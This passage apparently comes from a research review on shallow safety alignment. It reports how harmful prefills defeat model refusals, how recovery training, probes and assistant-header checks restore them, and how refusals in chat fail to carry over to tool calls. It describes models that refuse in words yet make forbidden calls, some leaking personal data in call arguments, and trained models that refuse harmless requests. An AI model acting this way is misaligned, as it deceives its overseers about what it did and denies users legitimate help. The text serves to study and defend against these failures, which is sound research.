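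However, the correction was strong, with a target two or three times the larger of the two signals at the assistant header. The experiment therefore shows that a strong enough refusal signal can overcome a harmful opening, but not whether the model's original signal would have been enough. In Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions worked almost as well, lowering the attack success rate on one set of requests from 82.7% to 0.3%. Almost any disturbance seems to have stopped that model's harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5, pushing in random directions left the rate above 45%.

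Examples in the prompt can also help a model recover. Xue and colleagues showed models a few sample answers that began by agreeing to a harmful request and then turned to a refusal with "however". On AdvBench, this lowered the attack success rate from 86.7% to 0.2% for Falcon 7B and from 92.5% to 15.0% for Vicuna 7B, as scored by the judge model. Examples that refused from the first word left Vicuna's rate at 93.7%. The method had less effect on Mistral 7B and made most of the models refuse many harmless requests. Even so, several models could already abandon a harmful answer after seeing examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues classed "however" as a stylistic word, but in these examples it marks the point where the answer stops being harmful.

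The evidence favours the second reading, at least for small models. In one of Kwon's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests, whether or not they contained alarming words, so its refusals depended on what the user was asking for, which is hard to describe as a style. But being able to read a harm signal from the model doesn't prove that safety training created the signal, since a base model could also learn to recognise harm from ordinary text. Safety training may mainly have connected that recognition to refusal, and made the connection strong only at the start of a response. Then the first reading would be partly right about what training changed, but wrong about what the model represents.

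### Models that reason before they answer

In a reasoning model, a prefill can go at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly tested the first. When an attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 or the Qwen3 reasoning models, nearly all the harmful content was in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers still counted these cases as successes, because the reasoning was usually well organised and detailed, and anyone running an open model can read it.

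The late refusals show that a harmful beginning doesn't always determine the rest of the output. They fit both readings, because the final answer has its own opening, where safety training would make a refusal likely, and the model may also have represented the harm all along. Either way, a study of final answers alone would miss most of the harmful text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much more resistant to prefills in its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. Only 25% of requests had at least one success in 115 attempts, compared with at least 99% without the reasoning stage. Much of the model's resistance therefore seems to depend on reasoning about the request before it answers.

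Skipping the reasoning also had a drawback for the attacker, because it made the model less accurate. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. But many harmful requests are for facts and need little reasoning.

Reasoning didn't reliably protect models even when they used it. An opening tailored to gpt-oss-120b had an attack success rate of 92.2%. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the other recent models, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general one. Both models had resisted general openings better than earlier models, so some of their apparent progress may be limited to the openings the researchers tried first.

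These figures come from automatic judges, and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Most of the requests were also fairly general. Technically difficult requests might give different results, particularly if the prefill disrupts the reasoning the model needs to answer them.

### Who can still use prefills?

People who run an open-weight model themselves can use prefills and also turn off any separate filter that checks requests and responses. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company decides whether to allow prefills. Several providers' interfaces still supported prefills in early 2026, according to Struppek and colleagues.

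Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response* limited prefills to requests without extended thinking. Anthropic later withdrew the feature from its newer models. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a prefill returns an error on the newest models, and recommends instructions in the system prompt instead.

Thinking is also always on in these two models, and the interface ties each block of thinking to the conversation that produced it. If a developer changes earlier messages and then sends the old thinking back, the request fails by default. This makes it harder to combine a model's real reasoning with an altered history.

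Blocking prefills protects a hosted model from these attacks, but it doesn't make the model better at recovering once a harmful answer has begun. Anthropic still tests that ability, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but became slightly more susceptible to prefills. A model can therefore get better at handling harmful requests in ordinary use while getting slightly worse at recovering from a harmful opening.

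## Can a model stop and refuse halfway through?

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no examples of a harmful answer that turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues supplied some and tested whether the model would learn from them. Each of their recovery examples combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They give the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and train it to write the refusal next. In the resulting text, the harmful answer breaks off abruptly.

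Training minimised the following quantity:

α · E[ −ln P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −ln P(y′ | x′) ]

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. The second term keeps the model close to its original answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. The value of k was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and a random number from 1 to 100 the rest of the time. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and used only 256 harmful requests.

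Afterwards, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers. The model's behaviour changed too.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
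| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training examples contained no optimised requests or unusual sampling settings, yet attacks using them succeeded less often. This supports the idea that these attacks work partly by getting a harmful answer started. But optimised text still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, possibly because it stays in the context and keeps influencing later tokens.

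### Harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens

The longest prefill in these tests was 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the model had trained on. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried prefills of tens to thousands of tokens. They took these prefills from harmful answers, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, written by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. After each prefill, they let the tested model continue and searched its next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

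On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models with ordinary safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short prefills better, but its refusal rate was below 25% after a 100-token prefill. Models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time after a 500-token prefill.

Recovery training became less effective as the harmful text grew longer, and Zhang and colleagues describe a race in which an attacker only has to supply more text than the model trained on. But the protection extended well beyond the trained length. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four datasets, while the recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61%.

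These models are at least a generation old. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and has since released Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The search for stock phrases may also have missed some recoveries, including any refusal after the 50-token window.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was among the models with low rates, which seems to conflict with Struppek and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills. However, most of that resistance disappeared when the prefill skipped the model's reasoning, as the prefills that produced the low rates probably did.

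### Bringing the refusal back with the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues then found a way to restore refusals without changing the model's weights. In a chat format, the assistant header marks where the assistant's turn begins. They inserted it in the middle of the response:

1. Software pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a copy.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
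3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the answer ends there. If not, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The method raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Gemma 2 9B, which had almost never refused at that point, refused 79% to 94% of requests, depending on the dataset. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

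The model probably refuses after the header because the header starts a new response, and safety training has repeatedly taught the model to refuse at that point. It does so even though a long harmful answer comes before the header.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's activations at an inserted header token. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, and in the prefill tests it flagged nearly 100% of harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It did so even in the DeepSeek model, which often failed to refuse after the header. Activations at the last ordinary token of the answer distinguished harmful and harmless answers less well.

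In one example from Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then became strongly active at the inserted header. This suggests that the model can detect the harm far into an answer but doesn't normally refuse in response. Kwon's interventions restored refusals mainly when made early in a response, but the header works hundreds of tokens later.

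Some of the probe's accuracy may come from learning one model's writing style, because the same fine-tuned GPT model, trained to comply, wrote both the probe's harmful training examples and the prefills used to test it. That style can't explain all of it, because the probe also cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%, and Gemma wrote the harmful answers itself in those tests.

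The experiments also don't show when the model judges the text to be harmful. It may track the harm as it writes, or it may assess the earlier text only when the header arrives. In both cases the information is available, but ordinary generation lacks the step from recognising harm to refusing.

Recovery training adds that step, but further fine-tuning can easily remove it. After only 50 training steps on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer fell from about 90% to 10%. The probe still flagged more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original did under ordinary fine-tuning, but a test that begins 100 tokens into a harmful answer is probably harder.

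### Training a model to recover from any point

Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also be diverted into a harmful answer after it has started to refuse. A model therefore needs to be able to recover at any point in its response.

To train this, they took a harmful request and its refusal, and made 32 versions in which the refusal turned harmful at a random point. They gave each version a score:

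Φ = H − R

H is the average log probability per token that the model gives to continuing the harmful text. R, which measures how readily the model would refuse again, is the highest average log probability among four short ways of restarting the refusal. Training then used the version with the highest score, the one the model handles worst.

For example, suppose one version has H = −1.0 and R = −3.0. Then Φ = 2, and the harmful continuation is about 7.4 times as likely per token as the refusal. If another version has H = −2.5 and R = −1.5, then Φ = −1, and the refusal is already more likely per token. Training would use the first version, where the model has more to learn.

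Lyu and colleagues compared this method with two others, starting each time from Llama-2-7B-Chat and using the same harmful requests and refusals. The table shows how often attacks succeeded as the harmful passage grew from 25 to 100 tokens.

| What the model learned from | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
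| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening helped a great deal in both tests, but more in the one that resembled the training data. Lyu and colleagues say that this protection "transfers poorly", which seems a little harsh, since it still prevented more than half of the successful attacks within a refusal. Their version of recovery training used a fixed opening of 50 tokens, while Qi and colleagues varied the length, so their results may not show how well the original method transfers.

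Their own method gave similar results on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 2 9B, it was much better within a refusal but worse at the start, where attacks succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for training on harmful openings. With every recovery method, attacks succeeded more often as the harmful passage grew longer than the 50 tokens used in training.

### Other ways to make refusal last

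Bach and colleagues extended safety training to later tokens without writing examples of mid-response refusals. Their method builds on the idea that safety training is incomplete wherever the base model's preferences remain. At each position in a harmful answer, it finds the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the fine-tuned model, and penalises the scores that the fine-tuned model gives them. The model also learns from a "teacher" that exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning:

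teacher's score = 1.2 × fine-tuned score − 0.2 × base score

If the fine-tuned model gives a token a score of 5 and the base model gives it 3, the teacher's score is 5.4. If the two models' scores are swapped, the teacher's score is 2.6.

The attack success rate with prefills fell in all four models they tested:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
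| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Qi and colleagues' recovery training did about as well on Llama 2, with a rate of 0.8%. In Qwen3-8B, the number of safe responses that included explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384, so the method did more than add a stock refusal, at least in that model.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* instead trains a model to refuse without depending on a single direction in its activations. In many models, removing one such direction, called the refusal direction, is enough to stop refusals. The researchers removed this direction and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then found the new direction the model had come to rely on, removed both, and trained again, for up to ten rounds. In the resulting Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate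 only from 0% to 1%.

This training more than halved the average success rate of prefills, although it didn't include half-written harmful answers. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Prefills still succeeded against it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though it was the most resistant of the five models to jailbreak prompts, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. A model can reliably refuse at the start of a response and still usually fail to stop once a harmful answer has begun.

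*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) trains models to assess the request and write an explicit decision before they reply, on the premise that a few tokens will settle the response. In the simpler version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly deciding to comply or refuse, based on whether the conversation is known to be harmful, and then giving a reply. On harmful requests spread over several messages, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to assess and decide without this training gave 66.3% and 71.8%.

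This training moves the peak in KL divergence from the opening phrase to about where a decision would normally come. The researchers measured the divergence on answers that the original model had written directly, without an assessment or a decision, so the peak shows only that the models differed most at that position.

The researchers got better evidence by replacing the models' decisions with ones they had written. Even the untrained models always replied safely after a decision to refuse. After a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, so training had also changed how the models wrote their replies.

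The researchers tested the limits of that protection by writing in a decision to refuse, followed by the start of a harmful reply. As they supplied more of the reply, the trained Llama model gradually became less safe, while the trained Qwen3 model became about as unsafe as the untrained one. ShallowDefend is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, so it doesn't solve the problem of prefills.

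### How many harmless requests do the models refuse?

A model could pass all these tests by refusing almost everything. XSTest checks for this with harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used it to compare its method with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. In the table, each percentage is the share of 50 harmless requests that the model answered, and the second number is the model's MT-Bench score out of 10.

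| Model | Original | Recovery training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72%, 6.0 | 30%, 5.0 | 46%, 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98%, 6.4 | 26%, 3.8 | 92%, 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98%, 6.8 | 40%, 4.0 | 88%, 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100%, 6.8 | 100%, 6.8 | 76%, 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94%, 7.0 | 98%, 4.8 | 96%, 7.1 |

Recovery training made several models much less useful. Llama 3 8B went from answering nearly all the harmless requests to refusing about three quarters of them, and its conversation score fell sharply. Qi and colleagues had reported a much smaller decline, with their model's win rate against DaVinci003 falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But that test used general instructions, which rarely sound harmful.

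The comparison also favours fail-closed training, because its training data included 200 other requests from XSTest. The sample was so small that a difference of two percentage points is a single request.

Recovery training also does not always make a model refuse more harmless requests. In the table, it did not have this effect on Gemma 2 9B, although it did little to protect the model from jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a recovery-trained version of the same model that often refused after long prefills. It refused 12.8% of XSTest requests, compared with 14.0% for the original. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

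ShallowDefend made models refuse more harmless requests. With the simpler reward, refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. On XSB, another set of harmless requests, both trained models refused more than half. Average scores on six general benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. Conversation quality fell slightly for Llama and rose for Qwen3, but Qwen3 had improved about as much from the instructions alone.

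Checking the response from outside disrupted ordinary use less. On Gemma 2 9B, inserting the assistant header triggered a refusal on 6.2% of XSTest requests, and the probe flagged only 0.4%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, neither method interfered with more than 2% of answers. But a user may see some harmful text before the next check.

The drawbacks of the other two methods are less clear. Bach and colleagues found almost no change on five general benchmarks, but these use multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which would not reveal a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Lyu and colleagues included ordinary instructions in training to keep the model useful, but they compared the three methods only on attack success.

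### A limit of the training data

Recovery training shows that fine-tuning can change more than the opening of a response. Examples based on 256 requests changed the model's predictions throughout harmful answers and made it refuse partway through them. The comparison by Lyu and colleagues is especially informative because the requests and refusals were the same in each case. Placing the refusals after harmful text protected the model far better than placing them at the start. An unexpected refusal produces a large gradient wherever it occurs, so training can change predictions late in a response when the data contain tokens the model doesn't expect there.

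Shallow safety alignment therefore comes mainly from the training data and objective. Results from Bach and colleagues also support this, since they changed later behaviour by altering the objective, without needing examples of mid-response refusals.

The results of recovery training partly fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. The refusals use much the same words as before, only later in the response, and the small number of examples suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. But the model also has to learn when to refuse. It has to judge from an answer's content whether to break it off or finish it, and that decision changes what the user receives. The models that began refusing harmless requests had learned the refusal phrase but had not learned to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones well enough.

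The weaker protection after 500 tokens could also be a result of the data rather than a limit of fine-tuning, because the recovery examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens. Training on much longer harmful openings would test this, but it might not make the protection last. Recovery examples train a model to break off its answers, which conflicts with ordinary instruction data that train it to continue them smoothly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this conflict is why refusals drop sharply with longer prefills, and it could also explain why 50 steps of ordinary training undid most of the protection.

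## Does a refusal in words carry over to tool calls?

In the tests so far, the harm was in the text a model wrote, so replacing that text with a refusal removed the harm. When a model can use tools, one response may contain both a refusal and a tool call, and the software runs the call regardless of the text around it. A refusal in words therefore prevents the harm only if the model also doesn't make the call.

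### A tool call, token by token

Developers usually describe each tool to the model before the user's request. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description contains a name, a sentence about its purpose and two arguments, the city and the temperature unit. The model then writes a call in a fixed format, one token at a time, and software adds the result to the model's context.

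Suppose a hotel's assistant has a tool for cancelling bookings, and a guest asks what it would cost to cancel. In this invented example, the model could write either of two calls:

```
{"name": "cancel_booking", "arguments": {"booking_id": "4471", "preview": true}}
{"name": "cancel_booking", "arguments": {"booking_id": "4471", "preview": false}}
```

The first call returns the cancellation fee and leaves the booking alone. The second cancels the room.

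| Part of the call | In the example | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Braces, quotation marks, colons | The software finds no valid call |
| Function name | cancel_booking | A different function runs, or none |
| Argument names | booking_id, preview | The call fails, or a default value applies |
| Values | 4471, true | The wrong booking, or a real cancellation |

Suppose the call takes 25 tokens, and the base and fine-tuned models have the same first choice at 24 positions. At the other, the fine-tuned model chooses "true", which the base model ranks second after "false". Lin and colleagues' scheme would class 24 positions (96%) as unshifted, one as marginal and none as shifted, even though one model would answer the guest's question and the other would cancel the room.

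Sorting these tokens by appearance doesn't work well. Braces and quotation marks look like layout, but leaving one out can stop the call from running. Replacing a function name with a synonym is usually an error too. A few choices are matters of style, such as extra spaces or the order of the arguments, which don't change what this call does. A value can also contain prose with its own tone, such as the body of an email.

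Differences are easier to sort by effect in tool calls than in prose, because a program can compare the function and the values in two versions of a call. So "style" still has a meaning in a tool call, but it covers much less than in a chat answer.

The studies below test whether fine-tuned models that refuse harmful requests in chat also avoid making harmful tool calls. They don't compare base and fine-tuned models token by token.

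### Refusing in words after making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model acted as an assistant in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law or computer infrastructure, with four or five mock tools that returned invented data. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for data the assistant should not access, and two controls with requests for permitted data. Repeating these with different prompts and settings gave 17,420 data points, 13,533 of them from the forbidden requests.

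For a run x, let F(x) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted. The GAP measure is

GAP(x) = 1 if the final message refuses and reveals no protected data, and F(x) is not empty; otherwise 0

A low GAP rate doesn't mean a model is safe, since a model that made every forbidden call and never refused would score zero. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore also report how often a model made no forbidden call. They measured this with three system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools first.

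| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

The safety-reinforced prompt helped every model, but in 219 runs with that prompt (about 5%), the model still refused in words but made a forbidden call. This happened with all six models. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it reached 79% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

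Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal only in the final message, after the model had finished calling tools. In some of these cases, the model might therefore have fetched the data, seen that it was sensitive and then declined to share it. They argue that the call is already a violation, which is reasonable when the model had no right to the data. But in such a run the model refused too late, and it may not have decided to refuse until after the call.

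Some of the refusals may also have been reports that a call had failed. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls after the model attempted them, and the GAP counts include these runs.

In some GPT-5.2 runs, the model replaced personal data with placeholders in its text but put the actual values in the arguments of its tool calls. This pattern is harder to explain by the order of events.

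Much of the variation between models came from how often they used tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no call in 74% of runs and DeepSeek in 7%. Among runs with at least one call, 24% of Claude's were safe, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude because it excludes runs without a call, and making no call is often the right way to refuse. Tool avoidance also explains most of DeepSeek's odd result, since the tool-encouraging prompt raised the share of DeepSeek runs without a call from 7% to 35%.

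### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, began with requests that a model had refused in chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group made the same request in a chat without tools, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Half of the groups contained harmful requests and half harmless ones.

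The experiments used five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. The software checked each tool call against 20 fixed rules for problems such as a missing approval or a request for protected data, but didn't run the calls.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, and let m be the type of tool prompt. Then

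D_m = (number of requests in R that led to an unsafe call under m) / (number of requests in R)

Suppose a model refuses 6 of 10 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it makes unsafe calls on 2 of those 6 and on 3 of the other 4. Its unsafe-call rate is 5 in 10, or 50%, but its conditioned divergence is 2 in 6, or 33%, because that measure includes only the requests it refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, ordinary tool prompt | Conditioned divergence, ordinary tool prompt | Conditioned divergence, with pressure |
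|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice as high. The chat refusal rate therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave with tools. Most of the gap was already present with ordinary wording, before any pressure was added. An instruction to be safe lowered the divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

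Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate on harmful requests doesn't show that it chose its calls carefully.

GAP counts only runs in which the model both refuses in words and makes a forbidden call. Conditioned divergence compares separate runs, so it also counts cases where the model makes the unsafe call without refusing in words.

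Some of Gupta and colleagues' examples meet both descriptions. In one, a user asked Gemma for a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma's text refused and asked for the patient's ID, but the same response contained a call with an invented ID and the option to include protected health information set to true. In another, Gemma wrote that it was only simulating a call. The call may have been meant as an illustration, but it was correctly formatted, so the software logged it as real.

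### What counts as an unsafe call?

Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they are crude. One of Gupta and colleagues' rules searches a call's arguments for words such as "contraindicated", so a doctor's harmless check for contraindicated medicines could violate the rule. In four of the six fields that Cartagena and Teixeira studied, any call to a tool that accessed protected data was forbidden, whatever its arguments.

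Gupta and colleagues' rules raised false alarms in 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira's did so in 3.8% of control runs overall, and in 14.2% for DeepSeek. These rates are too low to explain the main results, although DeepSeek's figures need more caution. The rules can also miss harm when a model combines several permitted calls to do something that no single call would reveal.

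Software can also misread what an agent says. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that agents stated with the actions they took. When a program searched free text for the decision, statement and action appeared to conflict in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. The rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the agents explicitly labeled their decisions. The free text often mentioned several options, such as calling or raising in a card game, and the program picked the wrong one.

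This kind of error probably affects the GAP results only slightly. Cartagena and Teixeira also searched for phrases, but their results agreed with those of a judge model in 97.1% of cases. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the search was stricter than the judge, so the published GAP rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

A harder problem is that the calls in these tests had no real consequences. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned data without checking permissions, and Gupta and colleagues' calls never ran. In a real system, a login, a permission check or a record of past actions might change what a model tries to do. The tests therefore measure which calls a model will attempt, not how much damage it would cause.

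### The refusal direction in tool settings

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the standard definition of the refusal direction. At a given layer and token position, it is the difference between two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Removing this direction stops many models from refusing, and adding it to the activations of 13 chat models made them refuse even harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

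Gupta and colleagues computed a direction like this from chat prompts, then measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along it just before the response began. This signal was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, they restored it. In each run with tools, they set the activation along the direction to its value for the matching chat prompt. The table shows how many unsafe calls this prevented and how many of the calls the model still made were unsafe.

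| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 89% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 80% |

Even where the method worked, it mostly did so by stopping the model from calling any tool. In Gemma, 87 of the 90 percentage points came from runs with no tool call. In the hotel example, the direction seems to affect whether a model calls the booking tool, but has little effect on whether it sets "preview" to true or false.

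Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still gave coherent text lowered the unsafe-call rate from 54% to 24%, but also lowered tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, preventing nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

The direction may also not have been a refusal direction in every model. Removing it should make a model refuse less, but after removal Qwen's refusal rate in chat rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. Only Command R's direction passed the usual check that removing it barely affects ordinary text. Llama's results are also uncertain because its unsafe-call rate was 29% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in the experiments on its activations. The direction helps predict unsafe calls, but these experiments leave much of the cause unexplained.

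### Is the cause the tools or the wording?

Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their tool prompts but not in their chat prompts, so the difference in behaviour could come from the wording as well as from the tools.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the two more carefully. They kept the text of each harmful request the same and changed its surroundings in steps:

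1. The model had no tools and answered in chat.
2. A system prompt described it as an agent and encouraged tool use, but there were still no tools.
3. The tools were visible, but the model had to answer in prose.
4. The tools were visible, and the prompt told the model to use them.

The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
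|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |

The agent prompt made little difference by itself. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even with an instruction to answer in prose. The system prompt at this step still contained a sentence encouraging tool calls, which conflicted with that instruction. Removing the sentence made the drop smaller, but refusals still fell in every model. The wording and the presence of the tools therefore each explain part of the gap.

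Refusals were still measured differently in the two settings, which could explain some of the gap. In chat, a judge model decided whether a response was a refusal, while with tools, a program checked for calls to the relevant functions.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that a direction in the models' activations, computed from chat prompts, still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But in chat the models refused even requests with a fairly low harm score, while with tools they usually refused only above a much higher score. Similarly, Kwon found that a model given a prefill complied even though its activations indicated that the request was harmful.

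They also found that tool prompts changed the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along randomly chosen directions. The weaker refusal signal may therefore be part of a general change in the activations, and isn't enough to show that tools specifically suppress refusal.

Pan and colleagues found that the format of the tool description contributes to the problem. They rewrote descriptions from JSON, the structured format used in the hotel example, into plain text that kept each tool's name, purpose and arguments. They then measured how well a refusal direction from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones in three small models.

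| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Tools described in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Nonsense words in the JSON format | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The figures are AUCs. Replacing the JSON with plain text restored much of the separation, but replacing only the meaningful words in the JSON with nonsense made little difference. A longer chat prompt without tools lowered the AUC much less than the JSON did, so length isn't the main explanation for the drop.

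The format of the tool descriptions also affected behaviour. Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether a request was safe before using any tools. On average, the models refused 45.0% of harmful requests with JSON descriptions and 70.6% with plain text. But GPT-5.4 mini refused more often with JSON (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%). Rewriting the JSON as plain text also removed some content, such as which arguments were required.

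Xiao and colleagues had found that asking for a list or a poem could change which harmful requests a model answered. Here, changing the format of the tool description had a similar effect, even though the request and the tool's purpose stayed the same. Pan and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action.

### Training on written refusals can reduce harmful calls

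The results so far could suggest that text and tool calls depend on separate processes. Cartagena and Teixeira propose a partial version of this idea, in which safety training mainly affects the process that produces text. The best evidence that text and tool calls are connected comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026).

The study tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each given one tool that fetched a web page. In each of 296 tests, the model received a web address and a harmful request to carry out using the page. In a harmless version, it only had to summarise the same page. The main measure was whether the model fetched the page.

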